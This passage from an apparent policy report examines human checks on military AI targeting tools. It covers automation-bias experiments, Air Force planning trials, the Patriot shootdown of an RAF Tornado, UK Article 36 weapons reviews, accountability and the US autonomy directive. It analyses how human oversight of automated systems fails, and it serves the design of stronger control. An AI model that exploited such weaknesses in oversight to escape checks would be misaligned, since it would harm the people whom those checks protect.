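The description of the adviser affected the cadets more than whether it was a person or a machine. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training, even though both were wrong equally often in the experiment. If the MOD tells officers that a tool has passed its assurance process, they will probably check it less, so the MOD also needs to tell them what the tests covered. An officer who knows that the artillery tool passed its tests in summer has a reason to check its output more carefully in snow.

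Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They think West Point's training may explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The public took the survey in 2022, before AI tools became as common as they are now. The cadets were volunteers, not experienced officers, and typically finished in 12 minutes, so the study provides little evidence about how people perform ten hours into a shift.

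Real targeting differs from the experiment in two other ways that probably make checking harder. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas the artillery officer first sees a vehicle already boxed and labelled "howitzer". The cadets' adviser was also wrong about half the time, so they had plenty of reason to doubt it. If the artillery tool is wrong once in 20 cases, the officer may approve a long run of good recommendations before she sees a bad one.

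### Machine-made plans

Checking a plan is more complicated than recognising an aircraft, because a plan can fail in many ways. In a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), the US Air Force has tested software that drafts plans. The first trial, held over two weeks in Las Vegas in April 2025, brought together serving personnel and software developers, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

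Henley (2025) reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that machines in the second trial produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Air Force said the software was about as accurate as people.

The 6,000 solutions amount to around 300 for each problem. Checking them all at 20 seconds each would take 33 hours, so a commander would see only the few that the software ranked highest. The check would then depend on the ranking as well as on the plans.

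In one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. A reviewer who spots the pattern behind a group of bad plans and gets the developers to fix it may therefore prevent far more errors than one who rejects bad plans one by one.

The U.S. Air Force reported that machines in the third trial took less than a minute to produce courses of action, the alternative plans a commander chooses from. Of the best system's plans, 97 per cent were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

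These figures compare the best machine with typical human performance and come from the organisation running the programme. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted the "unbridled enthusiasm" of the press release for the second trial with a conference speaker's more measured account days later.

Even if the numbers are right, they measure the quality of plans, not how well people check them. People who produce a sound plan less than half the time might still be good at spotting the three bad plans in every 100 from a machine, since finding a flaw is often easier than avoiding one, or they might approve all 100. The Air Force could test this by giving officers a mixture of sound and faulty machine plans and counting how many faulty ones they reject.

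*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a King's College London study, tested how advanced AI models made decisions in simulated nuclear crises. Because no people took part in the decisions, the study can show what models might do in a crisis but not whether a minister or general would catch a dangerous recommendation.

The study also cites survey research suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more believable when an automated system backs it, because people have less control. If so, a government might sometimes see an advantage in weakening its own human check.

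### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down an RAF Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the RAF's Board of Inquiry found.

The Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when it began to track the Tornado. Its computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

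Before firing on the Tornado, the crew checked whether it was friendly using an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, so the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send the encrypted IFF query but didn't have the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of who was flying where.

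The IFF check also added less than it seemed to, because the Patriot computer already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying an object as a hostile missile. When the crew got no reply either, they were largely seeing the same evidence again. A radar operator elsewhere who had followed the Tornado since it left Iraq could have given them new information.

The board found that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because the programmers had based them on missiles worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq. A Tornado descending to land met them. If the crew had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the US Army had trained its crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

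Ivor Caplin, a defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Caplin, 2004). The American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" (American Forces Press Service, 2004). Nobody was disciplined. The two findings are consistent, since a crew can follow every rule and still miss an error if the rules and equipment give them no good way to catch it.

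John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent more than 35 years working on Patriot and similar systems, warned the US Army in 1992 about the dangers of relying on automation. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He writes that commanders could say they had "positive human control" when they had little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

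The Tornado case is a useful warning for any targeting tool that gives its users little more than a conclusion, although Patriot was much simpler than today's AI and air defence allows less time to decide than most attacks on ground targets.

### What makes a check work

Independent information helps a reviewer most. Suppose two officers each catch 80 per cent of the artillery tool's errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 2 of the 50 errors get past both of them. If they look at the same blurred picture with the same label, the second officer may miss all 10 errors that the first one missed. If outdated records led to the American strike on a school in Iran, a second person reading those records would not have helped. The artillery officer needs another drone's view, a recent report from soldiers nearby or an up-to-date list of protected sites.

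Officers also need enough time for each check, but some recommendations can get less than others. If officers spent 20 seconds on each of 900 of the tool's 1,000 recommendations and five minutes on each of the 100 most dangerous, they would need about 13 hours, compared with 83 if they spent five minutes on every one. They shouldn't use the tool's own confidence to choose the 100, because mistakes it made with high confidence would then get the shortest check. The Army could instead choose every target near a road or a building, for example.

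Longer reviews also do little to help someone who has stopped paying attention. After the Patriot accidents, an American general asked Hawley's organisation how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to watch a reliable machine closely for long periods. Shorter shifts might help. Giving the officer some targets to find herself might also help, and would keep her in practice.

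Training needs to include the machine's failures. Hawley criticises the Army for drilling Patriot crews in procedures instead of giving them difficult cases that required judgement. The Army later taught crews how to question the system's classifications, but by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened their training. Similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when crews met a situation they hadn't practised.

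The British Army could also use exercises to measure what share of errors its officers catch. It might hide 50 wrong recommendations among 1,000 and count how many the officers reject. If they rejected 40, the estimated catch rate would be 80 per cent, but with only 50 errors the true rate could plausibly be between about 67 and 89 per cent. That is still precise enough to distinguish a good check from one that catches 30 per cent. Neither the Army nor the MOD appears to have published such a figure for ASGARD.

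Officers must also be free to refuse a recommendation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis, a similar air defence system. The Army favoured the automatic mode and taught its crews to trust it. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each aircraft and warned them that the equipment could be wrong. The two services therefore set very different expectations about when crews should disagree with similar technology.

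They also cite the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The organisation accepted the computer's figures despite substantial evidence against them. An artillery officer could face similar but milder pressure to accept a machine's output if her commander counted the targets she attacked each day, or if she had to write a report when she refused a target but not when she approved one.

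Even a cautious crew can fire by mistake if the interface does not make clear what a command will do. After the Tornado accident, American commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before they fired. An officer then saw what seemed to be a ballistic missile and ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile track was false, and the interceptor hit an American F-18.

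For the artillery tool, the screen could ask the officer what she sees before it shows the software's label, much as the West Point experiment did. This takes longer, but it makes her look at the vehicle. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research finding that the best designs encourage users to verify a machine's output independently. Explanations are a less reliable remedy, because those that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

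The MOD has to consider much of this before it buys a system. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) argues that accidents are more likely when operators can comment on software only in the final tests, when it is too late to change the basic design. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in use, and that the military should review them before it awards a contract. That is truer of screens and data links than of staffing or training. An officer can't consult a second sensor if nobody paid to connect it, but a commander can still improve staffing and training later.

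### When checking costs lives

People make mistakes even when the machine is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. Always putting human judgement above the machine's would not have saved the passengers.

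So the fair comparison is between a person with the machine, a person alone and the machine alone. If an officer without the artillery tool would pick the wrong vehicle 10 per cent of the time, she would make 100 errors in 1,000 strikes. With the tool and a poor check, 35 errors would get through. The Army would have a strong reason to use the tool and an equally strong reason to improve the check, since a good check would reduce the errors to 10.

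In missile defence, slow human checks can lead to deaths. If 20 ballistic missiles will arrive within two minutes and a crew needs 20 seconds to check each one, the crew can check only six. If the battery fires only on approval, the other 14 get through unopposed. Hawley, a critic of Patriot, accepts that such an attack clearly requires a high level of automation, and that operators who trust a system too little can also make it fail.

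The US military faced this problem in 2003. After the F-18 accident, the Air Force stopped Patriot batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Hawley writes that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested against one.

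When there is no time to check each shot, people have to do more to prevent errors beforehand. The Board of Inquiry's findings point to several measures that would have protected the Tornado without slowing the battery's response to a real missile. The programmers could have used narrower criteria for Iraqi weapons, and planners could have routed returning aircraft away from the batteries. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's IFF by radio signal after take-off, which could have revealed the fault in time to deal with it.

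These measures work best where the military controls most of what is in the sky. They are harder to apply to the five vehicles along the artillery officer's tree line. She will often have minutes rather than seconds to decide, and a civilian lorry has no transponder to identify it as friendly.

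## Legal review, responsibility and public scrutiny

If the artillery officer's check fails and the guns hit an ambulance, someone has to establish whether the Army broke the law. Lawyers should already have done part of that work, because Britain must examine whether a new weapon is lawful before using it.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Britain ratified the protocol on 28 January 1998 and has routinely reviewed new weapons since, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 12th July 2012* (2012).

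A small team of military lawyers conducts the UK's legal reviews of weapons at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a Ministry of Defence think tank outside the chains of command of the Navy, Army and RAF. The ministry's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) describes a team of one lawyer from each service, usually in post for three years, two of whom sign every review. In Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), the defence minister Baroness Goldie confirmed that the centre's lawyers still conducted the reviews.

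*DSA 03-OME Part 1 (JSP 520)* (2019), a Ministry of Defence (MOD) code of practice for buying weapons and explosives, requires the team buying the equipment to ask for a legal review three times: when the MOD commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular product, and before the product enters service. The lawyers ask what the equipment does, how accurate it is and how often it fails. They then consider whether a treaty bans it, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering or severe environmental damage, and whether forces can use it discriminately, meaning against military targets rather than civilians.

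The last test matters most for the artillery tool, but it is not very demanding. A tool that confuses ambulances with howitzers in snow can still pass if it can be used discriminately in other conditions, and the MOD's code doesn't set a maximum error rate. The lawyers can record limits on use, so they might approve the tool for open farmland but not for towns. They can't say in advance whether a particular strike will be lawful, because that depends on what is near the target that day.

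Evidence about learned software is also harder for lawyers to interpret. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that reviewers must understand the training process and the test results well enough to judge them, though they need not be engineers. Buchan also thinks a good review should help commanders understand how to use a complex system lawfully. The artillery officer might find a page on when to distrust the tool more useful than a certificate that it is legal.

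Fast procurement leaves less time for legal review. In 2016 the MOD allowed lawyers to review urgent purchases orally and write the full advice later. The 2019 code requires a review before urgent equipment enters service, and warns project teams that the technical information needed can take some time to obtain. A team using the new three-month route would have to request that information almost immediately.

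### Whether targeting software counts

The MOD interprets "means or method of warfare" broadly. Its published examples include target acquisition equipment, data links and "software used for processing target data". On that wording, the programs in the ASGARD prototype that found targets in drone video and matched them to weapons would need a legal review, even though a person approved each strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, also reads the phrase broadly. Its *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* quotes ICRC commentary that extends the phrase to weapons "in the widest sense" and to the way forces use them.

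The protocol doesn't define its terms, so it can be read more narrowly, and Buchan reports considerable disagreement among states and scholars. The U.S. Department of Defense describes its reviews as covering "weapons and weapon systems", and conducts them as a matter of policy because the United States is not a party to the protocol. A defender of the narrow reading could argue that a tool which only recommends targets injures nobody, since the officer makes the decision and the shell does the damage. On this view, lawyers should review the gun and train the officer.

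The broad reading fits targeting tools better. The words "means or method" would add little if they covered only munitions, and a ranking that an officer has no time to check can determine what she attacks. But the broad reading needs a limit, because otherwise even weather forecasts would require legal review. The MOD deals with this through "non-reviews", which are recorded decisions that something, such as a new tactical radio, falls outside Article 36.

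A general-purpose language model is harder to classify. If staff use it to summarise supply reports, a decision that it needs no legal review seems right. If one of them then asks it to rank targets, it is processing target data, and the MOD accepts that a novel use of existing equipment may need a review. The lawyers at Shrivenham could not know about the new use unless someone told them.

Retraining raises a similar problem. The Ministry of Defence counts "new versions of, or significant modifications to, existing weapons" as new. In its 2016 account, it goes further and promises another review after any change in a system's use or capability. The update that helped the artillery tool find howitzers under netting, but made it mislabel some lorries, would need a review under the 2016 account because it changed the tool's capability. Neither document mentions retraining, however, and the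 supplier could argue that the tool has the same purpose, screen and guns as before, and that new weights are not a "significant modification".

The lawyers' workload is a practical argument for the supplier's position. If the MOD had 20 such tools and each supplier retrained its model monthly, three lawyers would face 240 reviews a year. They could instead approve a range of tested performance and review a new version only if it falls outside that range. Changing a tool from recommending to firing unless vetoed should always trigger a review, even if the model stays the same.

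The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record that advisers asked for future AI toolkits to include guidance on Article 36. Someone at the same meeting suggested that suppliers build in "a dial for human involvement" so that users could set the limits themselves. A brigade could use such a dial to switch the artillery tool from human approval to human veto in a second, so lawyers would need to have reviewed every setting beforehand.

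### One ambulance, five people

Suppose the tool labels the vehicle under the tarpaulin a howitzer. The officer has 40 proposals waiting and approves this one after 20 seconds. The guns destroy an ambulance and kill three people. A week earlier the supplier had retrained the model, and its own tests had shown more mistakes with covered vehicles.

The strike may still have been lawful. Under Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If they did so and were still wrong, they did not break that rule. If they skipped a check they could have made, Britain is responsible for the breach, even if they relied on software and no court can convict anyone, and it may owe compensation.

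Convicting a person is much harder. The International Criminal Court Act 2001 makes war crimes an offence under English law, but the crime of attacking civilians or medical vehicles generally requires intent. Lawyers disagree about how far recklessness can be enough under the wider law of armed conflict, but ordinary carelessness is not enough. The Armed Forces Act 2006 covers some of the remaining cases by making it an offence for service personnel to perform a duty negligently.

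| Person | Part in the strike | Most likely form of responsibility | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Approved it in 20 seconds | Failure to verify, or negligence in her duty | She may have had no time and no second source |
| Commander | Chose the tool and set the pace | The same, plus possible liability for subordinates' crimes | He may not have known about the update |
| Approving official | Accepted the risk, assuming that officers would check | Internal discipline, with ministers answering to Parliament | The official approved a system, not an attack |
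| RAISO | Oversaw the organisation's process for managing AI risks | Internal discipline | The process may have been sound on paper |
| Supplier | Retrained the model and gave no warning | A claim under its contract | The contract may leave the checking to the MOD |

The officer's position would be less clear in the veto version. When Britain ratified the protocol, it stated that the duty to cancel an unlawful attack applies only to people with the authority and "practical possibility" to do so. An officer busy on the radio may have the authority but no practical possibility of cancelling the attack, which would shift attention to the commander who relied on her veto.

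The RAISO's role is also ambiguous. When an AI system passes from one MOD organisation to another, JSP 936 requires the new RAISO to "understand and accept the risk of using the product". But the MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* says that RAISOs are not responsible for "system-level assurance" or for operational deployment. A RAISO could therefore accept the risk of the artillery tool based on tests that someone else was responsible for.

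The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, illustrates the difficulty of dividing responsibility between a military and its suppliers. US forces used Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, in the campaign. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* cites a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said some military staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government was primarily responsible for the quality of the data. Palantir says that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets. If these accounts are right, some staff relied on Maven for a check that was mainly the government's responsibility. Palantir later added a function to look for inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence.

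British civil courts offer another route, at least for soldiers. In 2013 the Supreme Court let families pursue negligence claims over deaths in Iraq, including those of men killed when one British tank fired on another. The families argued that the MOD should have provided better target identification equipment and training. The court refused to extend the military's immunity for combat decisions to every earlier decision about equipment and training. A future claim about an AI tool might rely on that reasoning, but the case did not establish that the MOD owes the same duty to foreign civilians.

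### Does command responsibility close the gap?

Campaigners describe an "accountability gap" in which a machine contributes to a death and nobody is guilty of it. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, asks who bears responsibility when algorithmic targeting mistakenly kills civilians. The more the software does, the harder it is to find one person who had both the knowledge and the control to deserve punishment. If a strike hits a vehicle that software mislabelled, for example, the officer may not have known that the label was wrong, the commander may not have chosen the vehicle, and the engineer may not have intended to hit anything.

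Those who reject this argument say that commanders have always answered for the weapons they use. They argue that a commander who fires inaccurate rockets into a town cannot blame the rockets, and that the same should apply to an inaccurate model. Ministry of Defence policy rests on this principle, but the ministry says the operator is not solely responsible. It requires the governance chain to identify who is responsible for each contribution, including the correctness of training data.

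Command responsibility has a narrower meaning in law. Under the 2001 Act, a commander is liable for crimes by forces under his control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps. This requires a crime by a subordinate, and software cannot commit one. If the artillery officer made an honest mistake, the commander is not liable under this doctrine, though he may still be liable for his own decision, such as using the tool beside a hospital after reading that it often mislabels ambulances.

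Existing law deals fairly well with a commander who knowingly takes a terrible risk, but poorly with five people who are each slightly careless. The Tornado case showed that this problem is older than AI. AI can make such cases more common by adding more contributors, some of them in companies far from the war.

The MOD could reduce the gap without waiting for a new law. It could decide beforehand who must know about an update, who can stop the tool and who must explain a mistake. It would also need good logs. Hehir reports that when journalists and others pressed the US government about civilian deaths in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether the strikes had involved AI.

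### What outsiders can see

Every year, the board of each major MOD organisation must send the Second Permanent Secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance, supported by evidence that auditors can check. The public does not see these statements, but in October 2025 the MOD published a summary in the RAISOs' report, which it describes as a "high-level overview" of some of the work.

The report names the 17 organisations that had appointed RAISOs, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. According to the report, RAISOs wanted more consistent contract terms and warned that organisations without enough expertise might duplicate work or buy poor products. But the MOD does not attribute most of the findings to particular organisations, so readers can't tell whether a weakness affects the Army's targeting software or the Hydrographic Office's charts. The MOD promises in the conclusion to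 act on "the report's recommendations" but does not list them. No second report appears to be public, and JSP 936 requires annual statements but not an annual publication.

The minutes of the AI Ethics Advisory Panel give a better sense of the arguments inside the department. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) set up the panel in 2021 with the Second Permanent Secretary as chair. It had no power to make decisions. Drone Wars UK obtained minutes under the Freedom of Information Act and drew on them in *Military AI* (2023). They showed that ethical guidance was still in draft. By May 2024 the MOD was promising to publish minutes routinely. At that month's meeting, advisers discussed urgent purchases, and one view was that it would be "questionable" to trade robustness and reliability for speed.

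The panel's latest published minutes appear to be from 19 February 2025. Drone Wars UK says the MOD has since replaced the panel with the AI Expert Advisory Group, although the MOD's web page still describes the panel in the present tense. Public scrutiny will depend partly on whether the new group publishes its minutes.

Contract notices list suppliers and spending ceilings but include little about the authority a product will have. Parliamentary questions sometimes produce more information. Drone Wars UK compiled a list of 26 military AI programmes and reported that the MOD had refused to give any details of three RAF projects: Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. Yet UA.News' *UK Royal Air Force uses AI for electronic warfare* cites a parliamentary answer from the minister Luke Pollard that Deep Thought applies AI to data on enemy radio and radar emissions, so at least some information about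 that project was evidently safe to release.

Freedom of information requests can also reveal gaps in the MOD's own records. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported in November that the department leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. This finding is about documents and is not evidence that the MOD has lost track of AI in weapons. JSP 936 requires staff to label products made with AI, but exempts common office tools where the risk is low. A briefing on targeting rules could arguably be exempt or not, and without central records it would be hard to find out how often staff had used AI to help write one.

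Action on Armed Violence, a charity that studies the harm done by weapons, has raised wider objections. Its October study, *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), argues that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. In November, *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) also criticised the MOD for failing to record civilian harm. That failure would matter even if every AI system worked well, because without a reliable record of who died in British strikes, neither the MOD nor its critics could show whether the software had made those strikes safer.

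### The case for secrecy

The Ministry of Defence has good reasons to withhold some of this information. Legal reviews contain classified material on how weapons perform and how forces use them, and the ministry says national security will always limit openness about the reviews. Suppliers also have trade secrets to protect.

These reasons don't apply equally to all information. An enemy would learn very little from the number of AI systems lawyers reviewed last year, or the number they accepted only with limits. The MOD could also publish the date of a review and a one-line description of its scope. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* calls for mandatory testing and more transparency about how Britain uses military AI.

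An older case shows why it is worth confirming that a review took place. The campaign group Article 36 records that Nick Harvey, then armed forces minister, told MPs that a review had found Britain's depleted uranium ammunition acceptable under the Geneva Conventions. No such review had taken place, and Harvey apologised for an error made "in good faith" and ordered one. The MOD explained in 2012 that it had acquired the Charm-3 round before Britain ratified the protocol. A public list of completed reviews would have let an MP or the minister spot the mistake.

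### Looser rules at home, no treaty abroad

In February 2026 the Ministry of Defence (MOD) asked companies and experts for evidence on its regulations, starting with uncrewed and autonomous systems. *Review of MOD legislation governing autonomous systems* (2026) links this to a government target to cut the administrative cost of regulation to business by 25 per cent. The MOD wants a system "as permissive and simple as possible" and notes that civilian and military rules overlap. Removing duplicate paperwork for a drone test need not reduce safety, but the review's summary concentrates on faster delivery and does not mention accountability for mistakes. The call for evidence has closed, and the MOD does not appear to have published an outcome. Article 36 will still bind Britain by treaty, whatever the MOD changes.

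The government has resisted a new treaty on autonomous weapons. It has told the Lords that existing humanitarian law is enough, and the MOD says it uses UN talks to promote norms on how that law applies. The Red Cross and many campaign groups want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

States were due to review the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons, in November 2026. Drone Wars UK cites reports that larger military powers had weakened a draft text at the last preparatory meeting, but does not say whether Britain was among them. Britain's position at the November review is therefore uncertain.

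Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in June that British officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets. Since the MOD's published policy already accepts limits set in advance, the change under discussion may concern practice or unpublished rules.

Britain's argument that existing law is enough depends partly on states reviewing their own weapons properly. More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out such reviews. Britain is one of them, which gives it some standing to argue that the system can work. It would have more standing if it disclosed how many AI tools its lawyers had examined and whether they had ever rejected one.

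## How the United States delegates decisions to AI

The United States has no treaty duty like Article 36, so its controls on autonomous weapons depend largely on its own rules. The main one is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires top Pentagon officials to approve certain weapons before they are developed and again before troops receive them. The directive deals with weapons, so it has much less effect on software that finds and ranks targets for people to attack.

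### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class of targets, such as a model of tank.

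Under this distinction, the artillery tool is autonomous if a commander lets it fire at any howitzer inside an area marked on the map, because the commander has chosen only a class of target and the tool selects the individual targets. It is semi-autonomous if the commander tells it to destroy one battery that a drone has already found, even if the software decides when to fire.

| What the artillery tool may do | Likely American category | Senior review? |
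|---|---|---|
| Analyse or recommend | Part of a semi-autonomous weapon, or not a weapon at all | No |
| Act on approval | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Act unless vetoed | Autonomous, supervised by an operator | Yes |
| Act within set limits | Autonomous | Yes |

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. The main exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against attacks fast or numerous enough to overwhelm them. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Both apply only when the targets are equipment, so a base's automatic gun could qualify if it shot at drones but not if it targeted people. A warship's Phalanx gun clearly qualifies, but the veto version of the artillery tool doesn't, because it attacks enemy guns instead of intercepting incoming fire. The last exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic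 force against equipment, which could include some jamming.

Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and officials must document why each one is exempt.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends partly on intention, because it covers weapons with no mode in which they are "intended" to act autonomously. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". If the artillery tool had a mode for firing by itself, but the Army ordered soldiers never to use that mode, the tool might avoid senior review. JSP 936 would require a British team to analyse the mode anyway. The American directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its approved category, but that protection depends on commanders obeying the rule.

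As of 2019, no weapon was known to have needed the senior review, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon may have built few weapons that required this review, or it may have kept the reviews secret. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of how strict the reviewers are.

### What the reviewers must check

Three people must approve a weapon before formal development begins: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. Before the weapon is fielded, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, this time with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment.

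| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations of the equipment, procedures and training confirm this |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards work, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | There are plans for realistic tests, including enemy action | The tests are complete, and engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly |
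| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

At the first review, the three must also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must be able to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions. For example, the artillery tool would have to stop firing at four in the morning if the commander had authorised it only until then.

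The directive sets no maximum error rate, so a tool that mislabels one ambulance in 1,000 could pass or fail depending on the reviewers. It does go a step further than JSP 936 in that it has the research chief oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

The US rule on updates is more specific than Britain's. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the original approval. The update for howitzers under netting would raise this question on two grounds, because the enemy had a new countermeasure and the supplier had changed the model. Someone would still have to decide whether the changes were large enough to require new reviews.

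Reviewers can also ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. A waiver would not remove the separate duty to test the weapon. Experiments and exercises don't count as fielding, so troops can try a prototype before the second review. But calling a weapon a prototype doesn't exempt it from that review before troops use it in combat.

### What counts as human judgment

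The central requirement is that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, explains that the appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the setting and even the function. People can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and don't have to control it by hand.

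A commander who has studied the area and carefully drawn a box for the artillery tool could meet this standard, even if nobody looks at the individual howitzers. The phrase dates from 2012, and Human Rights Watch complained that the 2023 revision had missed an opportunity to clarify it.

The phrase is about as vague as Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement", and it also sets no minimum time for an officer to check a target. The American directive does require the officer's interface to distinguish her actions from the weapon's, show the state of the system, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A badly designed interface should therefore fail the review, but a system that meets these requirements might pass even if it gives her only two seconds to react.

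### An AI-first force and a late rewrite

In January 2026, the Pentagon adopted a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) contrasts it with the department's 2023 strategy. Both were meant to speed up operations, but the new one calls for redesigning military workflows and rethinking how to fight, based on what AI can do now. For example, where an analyst might once have found a vehicle, a colleague confirmed it and an officer chosen a weapon, software could do all three before anyone sees the result.

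The strategy did not replace Directive 3000.09, but it had a more immediate effect on suppliers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted them to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which led to the dispute with Anthropic. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* argues that his order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints.

President Trump made that reassessment official on 5 June. His *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The new version had to respect the chain of command and fit a policy of adopting AI faster, while keeping systems reliable and controllable. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rushed update could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce that risk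 if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

The deadline passed on 3 September. Military Times was still citing the 2023 directive on 16 September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version or announced a waiver. So the 2023 rules still apply on the public record, although a classified annex to the memorandum, also due in September, may add to them.

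On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the command is still a proposal, with a target date of 1 October 2027, but that the office preparing it already influences spending and testing. The US Army wants several kinds of autonomous system by the 2028 financial year, including "autonomous fires", which covers artillery and missiles. If those weapons choose their own targets, they will need the senior review twice under the present rules, which could soon give the three reviewers a lot more work.

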